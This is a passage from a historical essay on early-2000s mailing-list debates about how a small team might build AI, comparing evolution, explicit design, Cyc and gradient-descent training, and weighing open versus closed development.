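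The weak point was the connections between modules. Yudkowsky expected that at first two modules might work together only if whoever wrote one knew about the other, and a hundred modules form 4,950 pairs. He hoped that most pairs could communicate through a few central modules for goals and causes. He didn't know how much work it would take to combine modules, but he said that this work would largely shape the AI industry.

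### Could design beat evolution?

Yudkowsky replied to Leitl's challenge within hours. "Evolution is the degenerate case of intelligent design in which intelligence equals zero," he wrote, and he asked why a seed AI should test millions of blind mutations when it could test millions of intelligent ones. Matt Gingell, another list member, pointed out that evolution was an interesting way to start because it did not require an intelligent machine to exist already. Yudkowsky had described what a seed AI could do once built without answering Leitl's question of how people would build it.

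The 2002 paper has a better answer, which is that human designers can plan ahead. Natural selection has no foresight, so it cannot build a part that becomes useful only when other parts arrive. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a simplified eye whose five parts each depend on a different gene. If one individual in five carries each gene, only one in 3,125 has a complete eye. Selection therefore has to spread the parts one at a time, and each has to be useful before the next appears. A human designer can plan all five and install them together. Evolution also produced very complex animals long before any of them had general intelligence, whereas a designer could start with a crude but complete mind and use what intelligence it had to improve the rest.

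This argument about designers in general shows that a designer can take steps that natural selection can't, but not that a few people can take enough of them to build a mind. The same paper warns that the problem in AI is always harder and deeper than it looks, which is discouraging for a small team.

Yudkowsky was also sure that no simple principle would do instead. He blamed AI's failures on "physics envy", the hope that one discovery, like an equation in physics, would explain all of intelligence. One of his examples was neural networks, programs loosely modeled on brain cells. People had promoted them as having the same parallel architecture as the human brain, but he thought even comparing them to an earthworm's brain would be too generous. He granted that, with enough computing power, they could learn any problem in which small changes bring small improvements. But he thought they were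 tools that might help early in a project and couldn't replace a design.

### Leitl's recipe

In May 2000, before he had read Yudkowsky's new design, Leitl called evolution the only general method that certainly works for producing intelligence, since it had produced people. Evolution also showed that a process can create something more complex than itself. He saw two ways to use this: copy the brain's development, or breed something new.

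To copy the brain, researchers would have to image nervous tissue in fine detail, record from living neurons, and feed the results into a simulation. Leitl took this approach seriously, but he also objected that the brain may be too complicated to work out and is adapted to hardware quite unlike a computer's. In his message of 6 October 2000, he therefore took only general lessons from biology. Most of the brain's connections are short and very few are long, and genes lay down a great deal of an animal's wiring before birth.

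His recipe begins with two lists of numbers, one for what the creature senses and one for what it does with its muscles or motors. These are its only contact with the world, real or simulated. A network of simple units that can grow connects the two lists. Each unit holds some information, which he called state, and can change the state of connected units. He wanted enormous amounts of state, and more for less primitive creatures. He also wanted evolution to be free to produce several kinds of unit, differing in how much they store, how many connections they have and how they respond to their neighbors.

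In Leitl's recipe, the genome contains rules for how units behave, how connections form, change and disappear, and how the network is wired at birth. Listing every connection instead would make the genome far too long to search. Mutations can alter these rules and the machinery that turns them into a pattern. The procedure that makes the mutations is also part of the genome, so it can learn which parts to change, when and how often. The creatures then compete, and the cycle repeats. Leitl called the recipe preliminary and expected to revise it several times.

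He cared most about letting the mutation procedures themselves evolve. A random change to a computer program nearly always breaks it, so a population of programs can't improve gradually. In May he had suggested solving this problem first, with a population of small machine-language programs that modify one another inside a simulated computer, where crashes do no harm. If good mutation procedures emerged, later changes would be much less destructive. He admitted that nobody had any real idea how to write such procedures, which was why he wanted to evolve them instead.

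### What had evolution and design achieved by 2001?

Leitl's favorite evidence was a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the experiment. Thompson used a reconfigurable chip, which a computer can rewire by loading a new string of bits. The circuit evolved in a corner of the chip with 100 logic cells, controlled by 1,800 bits. Many people thought the task was impossible because the circuit had no clock and its cells reacted about 100,000 times faster than the tones varied.

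Thompson started with 50 random strings. The computer loaded each into the chip, played it ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored it by the difference in average output voltage between the two tones. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49 from the better scorers, with about three random changes in each. No circuit in the first generation could do the task. After 220 generations the best one copied its input to its output, and after 650 it had begun to respond differently to the two tones. By generation 4,100 it worked perfectly. The experiment took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on another project.

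The circuit was compact but strange, and no engineer would have designed it. Some cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson froze them, so they must have influenced their neighbors in some other way, perhaps through the power supply. In an exchange with Leitl in late 1998, Yudkowsky had agreed that evolved programs had strengths that human designs lacked. He compared human work to Lego, blocky and locally fragile, and evolved work to an arch of tightly packed wood splinters, beautiful and strong but upside down.

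But the circuit only distinguished two tones, which is far from what a mind does. Even this task required people to choose the scoring method carefully. Thompson's earlier attempts failed. They scored only whether the output voltage was above or below a threshold, which gave evolution no small improvements to build on. Leitl conceded in May 2000 that the method did not yet scale to complex tasks.

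His remedy, evolving the mutations too, would have made the search much slower. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist on the list, had tried something similar and described how much computing it took. To score one mutation procedure, a program has to run a whole population under it and test each member several times, because the results are noisy. With 100 procedures, 100 members per population and ten tests per member, each generation takes 100,000 tests, or nearly six days at Thompson's five seconds a test. Leitl replied that it would need clusters and evolvable hardware.

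Other researchers had more computing power. John Koza of Stanford began with about half a million random programs and let them evolve toward a design for an audio filter or an antenna, according to MIT Technology Review's *Origin of the Patents* (2001). Koza later reported in *Human-competitive machine invention by means of genetic programming* (2008) that such methods routinely matched human designers on problems of this kind. A computer can automatically score each candidate solution to these problems, but nobody had a comparable score for general intelligence.

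Hugo de Garis tried to build a brain from evolved circuits. *An artificial brain* (de Garis and Korkin, 2001) described a machine with 72 reconfigurable chips that could evolve a small neural network in about a second. It would do this up to 64,000 times, store the results in memory, and run them together as a brain of 75 million artificial neurons to control a robot kitten. Unlike Leitl, de Garis left the overall structure to human "brain architects", who would decide what each module should do, how to score it, and how to connect it to the rest. The machine would need about 18 hours to evolve all 64,000 modules, but people would need 32,000 hours to specify them, at the half hour per module that de Garis and Korkin allowed for human thought.

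The project had therefore only shifted the complexity barrier, since people still had to design a brain of 64,000 parts. *Hugo de Garis*, a profile on the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's website, says that the user also had to specify exactly what output a network should give for each input, which nobody can do for a skill such as dealing with other minds. De Garis said in the profile that real AI was many decades away.

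The kitten never got its brain. In August 2002, Broderick (2002) forwarded de Garis's own account to the list as *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*. De Garis's laboratory in Brussels had bought a machine for half a million dollars, but turning it on often cut off the building's electricity. After the laboratory moved to a building where the machine worked, its chief executive did not pay the full price, and the engineer who had built the machine switched it off over the internet. The laboratory went bankrupt in 2001. De Garis had seen his machine running for about a month. This sad story is about money and gives little evidence of whether the method would have worked.

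Sandberg had written that evolutionary algorithms were great for specialized modules but lousy at vaguer or more complex problems. On 2 May 2001, Leitl agreed that the field seemed stuck and that its reputation was getting worse. He thought researchers were doing little better than a random search because they used toy populations, ran them for too few generations and fixed the mutation procedure in advance. Biological evolution, he thought, must work in some cleverer way that nobody had identified. "To use evolution to produce solutions, we must first learn to evolve," he wrote, and he thought that getting past this obstacle might take several decades.

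Yudkowsky's side had one impressive example, Lenat's program Eurisko. Lenat (1983) reported results in eight areas, from number theory to the design of naval fleets. The journalist George Johnson described how Lenat entered a tournament of the game Traveller, which he had never played, with a fleet that Eurisko had designed. Most opponents surrendered within minutes, and one resigned without firing a shot. But Johnson also wrote that Eurisko took concepts from a human programmer and modified and combined them in a process much like evolution, so the best example of a designed AI was partly evolutionary. In an exchange on the Extropians list in early 2001, one member said that Eurisko, like the rival simulations of artificial life, lacked open-ended improvement.

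In 2001, neither side could point to a program that was progressing toward a mind, so Leitl was asking Yudkowsky for evidence that Leitl himself could not have supplied for his own method.

### Learning by gradient descent

Today's AI models come from a third method, training neural networks by gradient descent. Researchers had been doing this since the 1980s, and both sides knew about it. People write a fairly short program that defines the network and the training procedure, and the procedure finds the values of the network's parameters, or weights.

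Suppose a network has only one weight. It multiplies its input by this weight, and it should turn 2 into 10. If the weight starts at 3, the output is 6, which is 4 too low. Researchers often measure the error by squaring the difference, which gives 16. The program uses calculus to find which way to move the weight to reduce the error, and how steeply the error falls. It takes a small step in that direction, say to 3.8, and the output rises to 7.6. It repeats the calculation and moves the weight to 4.28. After ten steps, the output is almost exactly right, and the program has brought the weight to 4.99 without being given the correct value of 5.

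A language model has billions of weights and is first trained to predict the next piece of a text. The training program compares each prediction with what actually comes next and adjusts every weight slightly to make the right answer more likely. It repeats this over a huge amount of text. Later stages reward the model for good answers or solved problems. To predict well, the model has to pick up grammar, facts and some ability to reason, which it stores in its weights in a form that researchers still only partly understand.

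An evolutionary algorithm tries random changes and keeps the ones that help, whereas gradient descent calculates how each weight in a network affects the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Finding these effects by experiment would take 100 million trials for a network with 100 million weights. Backpropagation calculates them all in a single pass backward from the error, which takes about twice as much computation as running the network once. Gradient descent is practical for large networks only because of this saving.

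The code that people write can be very short. The programmer Andrej Karpathy published nanoGPT, which can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019. It has about 300 lines to define the network and about 300 to train it, though it relies on a large library of ready-made mathematical routines. The trained model contains 124 million weights. At 16 binary digits each, they take up about two billion digits, twice Turing's estimate for a whole mind, and nobody typed any of them. The leading companies write far more code than this, mostly to prepare data and keep thousands of chips working together, but none of it specifies how to think.

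### Which half of each claim survives?

Leitl was right that people would not write a mind explicitly. In April 2001 he said that people should instead define a measure of success, either formally or by teaching the system interactively, and let the system find the pattern of "little integers" that solves the problem. If "integers" is replaced with "weights", this is a fair summary of how companies now train models, including the stage in which people rate the models' answers. But he was wrong that the search had to be evolutionary and that it needed his special networks of cells.

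Yudkowsky was right that a directed search would beat blind mutation. He expected an intelligent designer to provide the direction, but it has mostly come from calculus, through gradient descent. Programs that test intelligent mutations, as he suggested in September 2000, now exist. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, has language models propose changes to a piece of code and keeps the versions that score best. But it depends on language models that were trained by gradient descent.

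He was also right that a mind is very complex, but he mistakenly thought that programmers would have to put the complexity there. Networks trained on pictures develop their own detectors for edges and textures, which are the kind of "notice" function that he planned to write by hand. A simple procedure can produce a complicated mind, given enough computing power and data, and he did not allow for this when he attacked physics envy.

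Training mostly helps a small team. If the builders of an AI had to write out every thought, the 3,000 years of labor Turing estimated would rule out any small group. A handful of people can write a training program, but training replaces their labor with computation and data, which they have to obtain.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and reward, described this change in his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he wrote, researchers kept building their own knowledge into programs. This helped for a while, but then general methods that could use more computing power overtook these programs. He named search and learning as two such methods. Like Yudkowsky, he considered the contents of minds hopelessly complex, but he drew the opposite conclusion, that people should stop trying to build those contents in and build only the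 methods that can find them.

Sutton does not think language models settle the matter. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he granted that they use enormous amounts of computation, but pointed out that they also absorb enormous amounts of human knowledge from text. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. Others hope to return to readable code. The LessWrong post *Constructability* suggests that a future learned model might write its own replacement in plain code, so that AI would no longer depend on deep learning, the training of large neural networks. The replacement would be an explicitly written mind, as Yudkowsky wanted, but written by a machine instead of by people.

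## Where would the AI get its knowledge and experience?

A newborn child has a human brain but needs some twenty years of looking, listening, handling things and going to school before it can design a computer program. If an AI starts out in the same condition, its developers have to raise it as well as build it, and a handful of people working in private may be unable to supply all the input it needs. Members of the mailing lists usually raised this objection in a few sentences of an argument about something else, and they did not estimate how much input a mind would need.

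### Raising a program

In May 2000, during the discussion of Yudkowsky's new design, Matt Gingell suggested that programmers should hand-code no more than a baby can do and let the machine learn the rest. He did not expect this to take forever, since a child stops touching a hot stove after doing it once or twice, without trying thousands of random strategies. Dan Fabulich disagreed, writing that a seed AI would need abilities that no baby has, such as observing its own thought processes in detail and improving them. Early in 2001 a list member posted *AI: Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals*, an article that proposed giving a robot a program for development and then having people "raise" it by interacting with it.

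Hal Finney came closest to stating the objection outright in April 2001, when he wrote that, however people achieve AI, "the machine will have to be able to learn about the world". He thought it could learn by being told, because people trapped in paralyzed bodies have still learned language fully. Jim Fehlinger, who thought that intelligence probably requires a body, answered, "By being told? No." Finney's view implied that a small team would have to find an enormous amount to tell its AI, and Fehlinger's implied that the team would need a robot as well.

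Two programmers starting with an empty program would have a harder task than two parents raising a child, because they would also have to supply what evolution has already built into the child's brain. In a message of October 2000, Leitl wrote that an animal is "anything but randomly wired" at birth. It comes "intensely prebiased" by everything that worked for its ancestors, and for lower animals this is enough. What evolution supplies may be compact, since the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce that information, and nobody in 2000 knew how to write its equivalent.

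Samantha Atkins applied the objection to an AI's understanding of people. Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence called the Sysop that would look after the human world. Atkins doubted that it could settle people's problems without having experienced being human. Fabulich replied that dog trainers learn to predict dogs without starting to think like dogs. Yudkowsky agreed. He argued that people have to sympathize in order to understand because they use built-in neural machinery that they cannot inspect, but an AI that had the source code for human emotions could simply run it. Atkins asked how the AI would get this source code. She suspected that it would first have to "upload" at least a few people (copy their minds into a computer). Her question exposed a gap in his argument, because he had assumed that the AI already had the information it was supposed to acquire.

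### Source code as a native environment

Yudkowsky's general answer would have suited a small team very well. In June 1999 a list member asked him whether his AI would live in a simple simulated space or would have to cope with full vision and natural language. Yudkowsky replied that AIs need a sensory environment to ground their thoughts, but already have one richer than any a human has seen: "What is the most elegant, beautiful, complex domain humanity has ever found? Code." In August he went further, writing that minds in general don't need an external environment as human minds do, because a mind can get arbitrarily complex input by observing itself. In the plan of January 2000 he called source code the "ancestral savannah" of computer-based intelligence.

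Code has advantages as a subject for an AI to learn. A computer can store it exactly, change one line, run it again and show the result immediately. A team can provide this experience without a robot, a laboratory or teachers. Working with code also gives a seed AI practice in programming, the skill it needs most.

But most programs deal with subjects other than programming. A payroll system handles salaries, holidays and tax law, and an AI that knew only code could find out whether the system crashes but not whether it pays people correctly. To surpass people across intellectual work in general, the AI would eventually have to learn about the rest of the world. People had little to teach it even about code. In February 2002 Samantha Atkins pointed out on SL4 that human experts have only a few good rules for deliberately improving software, and that skilled designers also rely on softer,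 even artistic considerations.

Yudkowsky expected gaps in the AI's common sense to show up early. He asked his readers to imagine a triangular light bulb. Most would picture a solid with four or five sides, although a triangle has three, and he remarked that "Cyc wouldn't know that". He thought developers would meet such problems when they tried to teach the AI to count to three, long before they trusted it with anything important. This is a sensible point about safety, but it doesn't address how a few developers would fill all the gaps they found.

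### Goertzel's baby on the internet

Ben Goertzel wanted to give his AI much more contact with people. His company, Webmind, had employed up to 50 scientists and engineers on the project but had just failed for lack of money. In an April 2001 article, Goertzel (2001, *Webmind*) wrote that any mind needs a rich stream of perceptual data, from which it can build ideas based on its own observations. It also has to act on a reasonably rich world and be acted on by it, and it needs a community of similar minds to understand itself.

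Goertzel planned to use the internet as the AI's world. He would start with a relatively simple "Baby Webmind" that would talk with people in simple English, ask about their preferences, read news and numerical data, and try to predict markets. Its teachers would improve its design as it learned, and would later teach it programming and the theory of AI so that it could work on itself. Goertzel partly agreed with Yudkowsky here, since he expected these subjects to be easier for such a program than "weather, sex and politics", which it could not experience directly.

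Three years later, Goertzel (2004) wrote in *Experiential Interactive Learning with Novamente*, a paper on the successor system, that learning from experience had been central to the project from the start, but that his group had not yet worked on it. A learner first needs a fairly sophisticated memory and learning system, which he said evolution gives to human babies but engineers have to build for an AI. Novamente's design was then about half implemented, and Goertzel's plans now included the problem Leitl had raised with his point about animals.

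### Cyc and the price of common sense

Douglas Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, proposed that people type the knowledge in. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down human common sense in a formal language so that a program could reason with it. Lenat (1995) gave examples: you have to be awake to eat, you cannot remember events that have not happened yet, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. He hoped that enough such facts would "prime the pump", after which Cyc would learn by reading. Molloy (2000) reposted Lenat's argument to the Extropians list in *pumping knowledge*.

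Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described the work in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023). A staff member would take a sentence such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet". Readers know that "its" refers to the horse, and that it would refer to the barn if "head" were changed to "roof". The staff member would write down that horses have heads and barns have roofs, then look for the broadest version that still usually holds, perhaps that animals have heads. Further entries stated that a horse has only one head, keeps it for life and does not share it with other horses. One general rule about biological classification saved the staff from entering roughly a hundred million separate statements that one kind of living thing is not another.

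In 1985 Lenat and his colleagues expected the main work to take about 150 person-years. By mid-2001 they had used about 500 person-years and $50 million. Yuxi Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the totals after forty years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or about $7 and eight minutes of staff time per rule.

At that rate, the two dozen staff in Yudkowsky's plan would have needed 83 years. Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams on Cyc usually got less done in total, because the work lost coherence and reporting chains grew longer.

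Cyc never learned by itself on the scale Lenat had hoped for. In a 2002 SL4 thread, a participant listed what it still lacked, including goal-directed behavior, tasks it set itself and a robust understanding of language. It did find paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how it spotted a possible case of insider dealing by inferring that two people who had once sat side by side must know each other. Liu concludes that the project failed. Marcus is kinder in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, pointing out that very few AI companies survive for forty years.

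The list members disagreed about the lesson of Cyc. In 1998 Hanson cited Lenat's view that progress now depended on collecting many small pieces of knowledge. Yudkowsky answered that "Lenat's wrong" and that Cyc had failed because common sense does not fit into a network of formal statements. Both could be right, since a mind might need millions of facts as well as a better way to represent them.

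### Text that people had already written

Language models get their knowledge from text that millions of people wrote for other purposes. Lenat had good reason to doubt that this would work, because nobody prints the fact that people must be awake to eat. Readers would find it confusing or insulting. But writers rely on such facts constantly, so a model that learns to predict their sentences picks up many of them. Researchers test for this knowledge with pairs of sentences like the one about the wet horse. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 resolved about 88 percent of a standard set without special training, though some of the sentences had probably appeared in its training text.

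Developers measure text in tokens, pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. Meta used about 15 trillion for Llama 3 in 2024, and Alibaba used 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025. A child who heard 15,000 words a day, somewhat more than recordings in American homes suggest is typical, would hear about 110 million words in twenty years.

| Learner | Words | Compared with the person |
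|---|---|---|
| Person aged 20 | 110 million | 1 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 225 billion | 2,000 times |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 11 trillion | 100,000 times |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 27 trillion | 250,000 times |

The comparison leaves out what the child sees. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about two megabytes a second through the optic nerves. That makes roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as Qwen3's training text. But much of this data is repetitive, and blind children also learn to talk and reason. The head start that evolution gives children probably explains part of the difference, as Leitl's argument implies, and a better method of learning may also explain part of it.

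No small team could have written this material. A typist working 2,000 hours a year at 40 words a minute would need over two million years to produce 15 trillion tokens. But small teams have been able to collect such text. In 2019 two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, rebuilt the private collection of web pages that OpenAI had used for GPT-2. In 2024 eight researchers, most of them at the company Hugging Face, published FineWeb, a cleaned collection of 15 trillion tokens. They started from the archives of Common Crawl, a small nonprofit that copies web pages and gives them away.

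The need for data was therefore real, but it did not rule out a small team. Yudkowsky had wanted the content of his AI to come from the whole planet, and people were already writing it online. In September 1999 he remarked that the internet was probably large enough for a program to answer questions in interesting ways by matching the form of the words alone. By June 2000 Google had indexed the full text of 560 million pages. At 500 words a page, that is 280 billion words, slightly more than GPT-3 was trained on. But nobody had enough computing power to use it this way. ASCI White, the fastest supercomputer of 2000, would have needed about 2,000 years to train GPT-3.

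Collecting text has since become harder. Many websites now block the programs that copy their pages, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by humans, and that developers would run out of it between 2026 and 2032.

After a model has learned from text, developers also train it in a way that resembles raising a child. For InstructGPT, in 2022, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank the model's attempts. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a GPT-3 model a hundred times its size. Companies have since hired far more contractors, but the early result suggests that a small staff can do this training once the model has learned from text.

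Atkins's doubt that an AI could understand people has held up less well. In 2025 Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six language models five tests of emotional intelligence, which ask, for example, what a person in a given situation probably feels. The models averaged 81 percent and people 56 percent. These scores don't establish that a model would treat anyone wisely, but the models learned to predict human feelings from people's descriptions, without living a human life or having the source code for emotions that Yudkowsky had assumed. This supports Finney's view that a machine can learn a great deal by being told.

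### Learning without human examples

A program can sometimes produce its own experience. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and learned by self-play: it played against itself and adjusted its network after each batch of games to favor moves that led to wins. Within four hours it played better than Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs. Self-play works because the rules fully describe the game and determine who has won. In domains like this, Yudkowsky was right that a mind can do without outside input.

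Mathematics and programming come close to this condition, because a computer can check many answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model called R1-Zero. People had still written the problems it trained on, but DeepSeek rewarded correct final answers without showing the model how people had solved them. The model's score on a competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6 to 71 percent.

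Andrew Zhao and colleagues removed the problems too. In their system, *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model writes a short program and chooses an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. The model then has to work out one of the three from the others, for example by predicting the output or reconstructing the program, and the computer checks its answer. The model also earns a reward for setting tasks that it can solve only some of the time, which keeps them usefully difficult. Starting from one trivial program, a model with seven billion parameters raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests by about ten points, and it did better than similar models trained on tens of thousands of examples selected by people.

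This closely resembles the program Yudkowsky described in 1999, which would learn by experimenting with code. But Alibaba had already trained the model on trillions of tokens, mostly human text, from which it had learned what a program is and how people reason about one. R1-Zero also started from a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues showed in 2025 how much this preparation matters. They used rewards to train two models of the same size on a number puzzle, in the same way. Alibaba's model reached about 60 percent accuracy, while Meta's reached about 30. Alibaba's model already tended to check its work and back out of dead ends, which Meta's rarely did. When the researchers showed Meta's model examples of these habits before the reward training, it caught up, even if the examples ended in wrong answers.

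Models can also generate text for training other models, which developers call synthetic data. Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens include trillions that earlier Qwen models produced. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that if each generation of models is trained only on the previous one's output, rare facts disappear first and the text eventually turns into nonsense. Other researchers avoided this collapse by keeping the original human text in the training data.

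## Would a small closed group know enough?

A team can gather training data from strangers on the internet, but its own members have to know how to build the system and notice flaws in the design. In September 2000, Samantha Atkins doubted that a few people working in private would do this, however bright they were.

### The exchange of September 2000

The argument grew out of a rival proposal, the "Earthweb", a network in which many people and programs would solve problems together. Alex Future Bokov, a list member, favored it and thought it would be easier to achieve than a superhuman AI. Yudkowsky had no confidence in it. He wanted to win as quickly and simply as possible, and said he had dropped the open-source industry from his January plan because it could go wrong in too many ways.

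On 23 September Atkins replied that she doubted "a small huddle of really bright people" working without outside reviewers. She wrote that in the development world she knew, a lot of theory, good intentions and optimism did not count as solid. She added that an open project would let other people use the technology in their own attempts to smooth the coming changes. She found the secrecy more arrogant than the plan to create a superhuman AI.

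Yudkowsky replied within seven hours that what mattered was whether the team could win, and he complained that few readers had understood his design. He added that if winning required a particular mentality, people could adopt it.

Six days later, Atkins conceded that she had asked the wrong question and asked a better one. She wanted to know why a few brilliant people in relative isolation would best serve such an audacious and urgent goal, when they could share their results and join a larger effort. This question challenges Yudkowsky on his own terms, because a team that overlooks a fatal mistake does not win.

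On 24 September, Yudkowsky and Atkins argued about persuasion. Yudkowsky trusted that most of the few people he needed would "Get It" on the first try. He remarked that a cynic might say talking to anyone else only made it more likely that somebody would shut him down. Atkins objected that he himself hadn't got it on the first try. Yudkowsky answered that getting it meant grasping the pattern in his thinking about AI, not being right about everything. A person who grasped the pattern could tell him he was flat wrong and still be arguing within it. He said that Mitchell Porter, who grasped it, had at least twice been right on a major issue where Yudkowsky was wrong. Yudkowsky could recall only one person who had come to see the pattern after a long quarrel. He meant to stay in the basement and finish the design while somebody else did the persuading.

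Later that night Yudkowsky considered a hypothetical case in which the bare information won over 80 percent of the people capable enough for the work and friendlier writing won over 85 percent. He did not think the difference was worth a 300 percent increase in the time he spent writing.

### Does choosing people who agree remove the errors?

In those figures, capable people are interchangeable. If the missing fifth is a random sample, the team loses a fifth of its candidates and can recruit from the rest. But some of them may stay away because they have seen a problem in the basic idea, and the team most needs to hear from these people. Atkins had made this point eight minutes before he sent the figures. She wrote that the pattern itself might have flaws, and that anyone who tried to point them out would then be excluded. She also noticed that his experience came from a selected group. The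 people on board had understood quickly, "or at least seemingly so in hindsight", and he had no comparable record of those who had drifted away.

Suppose each reader has a one-in-five chance of noticing a certain flaw. If ten readers judge independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. If the team chose the ten because they accept the assumption that contains the flaw, they will tend to miss it together, and the tenth reader adds almost nothing. Porter's corrections show that Yudkowsky's method of selection allowed criticism within the pattern, but it gave much less protection against a mistake in the pattern itself.

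In a real case from the list, Yudkowsky wrote on 18 September 2000 that, all else being equal, a superhuman AI "should be friendly". Atkins replied the next day that she, and apparently many others, did not find the arguments for this fully convincing. In December 2004, Yudkowsky told SL4 that earlier in his life he had been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. That belief was stronger than the one he stated in 2000, when he had already given up part of it. In about 1996 he had thought that greater intelligence brought both the ability and the tendency to see moral questions clearly, but by 2000 he claimed only the ability. Still, his critics were right to question this part of the design, which was among the most important.

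Yudkowsky wrote that the Extropians who pestered him about benevolence had not caused his mistake, but he suspected that earlier critics had. His parents and others had kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He thought this was false of people, got used to arguing that the two are connected, and then wrongly applied that view to AIs. Arguing with outsiders can therefore fix a designer's attention on whatever question they raise. But working in private would not have corrected his mistake, because he already held the belief. Outside criticism helps only if the people who control the design are willing to change it.

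Adrian Tymes, another list member, gave a different reason for publishing. In April 2001 he told Yudkowsky to post notes detailed enough for someone else to build the AI from them, even if they were incomplete. He warned that a person who keeps a design in his head can deceive himself that it is well organized. Tymes had once posted a calculator for plasma engines and noticed a mistake in his equations only afterward, though nobody else had pointed it out. So he had benefited from having to write for strangers. A team, unlike a designer working alone, can get some of this benefit by having its members explain their work to one another.

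### Should the work be open?

Yudkowsky's first reason for closing the project was that unfinished versions of the AI might do harm, by which he mostly meant economic fallout rather than misuse. He wrote that people would adjust if they had to live on this planet for another fifty years, but he expected the Singularity much sooner and preferred to avoid the disruption. Atkins answered that the disruption would come anyway, because businesses were already using AI in many ways and pieces of his project would add little. An AI industry later grew up without him, which supports her argument.

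Misuse is the more serious worry, and it depends on how fast an AI improves. *Should AI Be Open*, an essay on the Future of Life Institute's website, grants that openness makes sense if AI moves slowly past the human level, because many roughly equal AIs will then exist. If it moves very quickly, whoever is careless enough to go first may leave no time for anyone to respond. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, took up this argument in an email to his colleagues that Willison (2024) quoted. If a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, he wrote, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, though sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Yudkowsky had also moved away from openness in 2000, as his estimate of the time left grew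 shorter.

By July 2001 Yudkowsky also had engineering reasons. A list member had asked why the Institute did not put its project on SourceForge, a website where volunteers write software together. He gave three answers, based on the writings of the programmer Eric S. Raymond:

- Open source works best when people already understand what they are building. Linux, for example, was not the first version of Unix.
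- An open project needs running code that does something impressive before it attracts anyone, and a general AI might take a great deal of work before it could do anything at all.
- Volunteers work in loose coordination, whereas an AI would need a very tightly knit team, especially at the start.

He was still willing to release programming tools that might be useful to others. His open-source plan of January 2000 had also relied on Raymond's writing. The two positions are compatible because Raymond thought volunteers could test, debug and improve a program in the open but would have great trouble starting one that way.

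These are good reasons for letting only a few people write the code, but not for keeping others from reading it. A tightly knit team can publish its work, refuse every outside contribution and still learn of its mistakes from readers. Of the reasons Yudkowsky gave, only the danger of misuse is also a reason to restrict who reads the code.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, made the fullest case for publishing an AI's design in *Open Source AI* (2008). He was responding to Yudkowsky's later hope of proving that an AI would stay friendly as it changed itself. If no such proof is possible, Hibbard argued, the next best thing is to have as many intelligent people as possible look for flaws in the design. If a proof is possible, it may well contain errors, and publication is the best way to find them. He also argued that the designers of a superhuman AI act on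 behalf of everyone, whether they like it or not, and will be intensely tempted to serve themselves, so the rest of humanity must be able to see what they are doing.

Hibbard answered the worry about misuse by saying that competent, well-meaning people would have to build AI faster than others. This works only if they stay ahead after giving their designs away. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he added a better argument. He expected the first human-level AI to need so much computing power that only a few institutions could supply it, which would make a secret project hard to hide and let governments stop it. He also asked how anyone could know that a supposedly good developer working in secret really was good.

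Hibbard's evidence came from his own open-source programs for displaying scientific data in three dimensions, the first of which he released in 1989. None of his fears about releasing it came true, and users surprised him with their generosity. He called this anecdotal, and a malicious user could do very little harm with a program that draws pictures of the weather. Other open projects show that publishing code does not guarantee that anyone will examine it. In 2012 the developers of OpenSSL, free software that protected a large share of the world's websites, released a version with a bug that let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. Anyone could have found the mistake in the published code, but it took two years for people outside the project, at Google and a Finnish security company, to report it.

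The case for outside readers is harder to apply to modern models, because nobody can look through billions of weights for a mistake the way a programmer looks through code. Outsiders who have the weights can still test the model as often as they like. Willison (2026) quoted an open letter of July 2026, signed by 235 companies, which warned that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The signatories included Nvidia and Amazon, which sell chips and computing and so have a commercial interest in widely available models. The most complete releases include much more than weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026) comes close to what Hibbard wanted, because the K2 Team at a university in Abu Dhabi published six language models together with 380 intermediate versions, 21.6 terabytes of training data, the logs of 58 training runs and the code.

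### Why more people may not help

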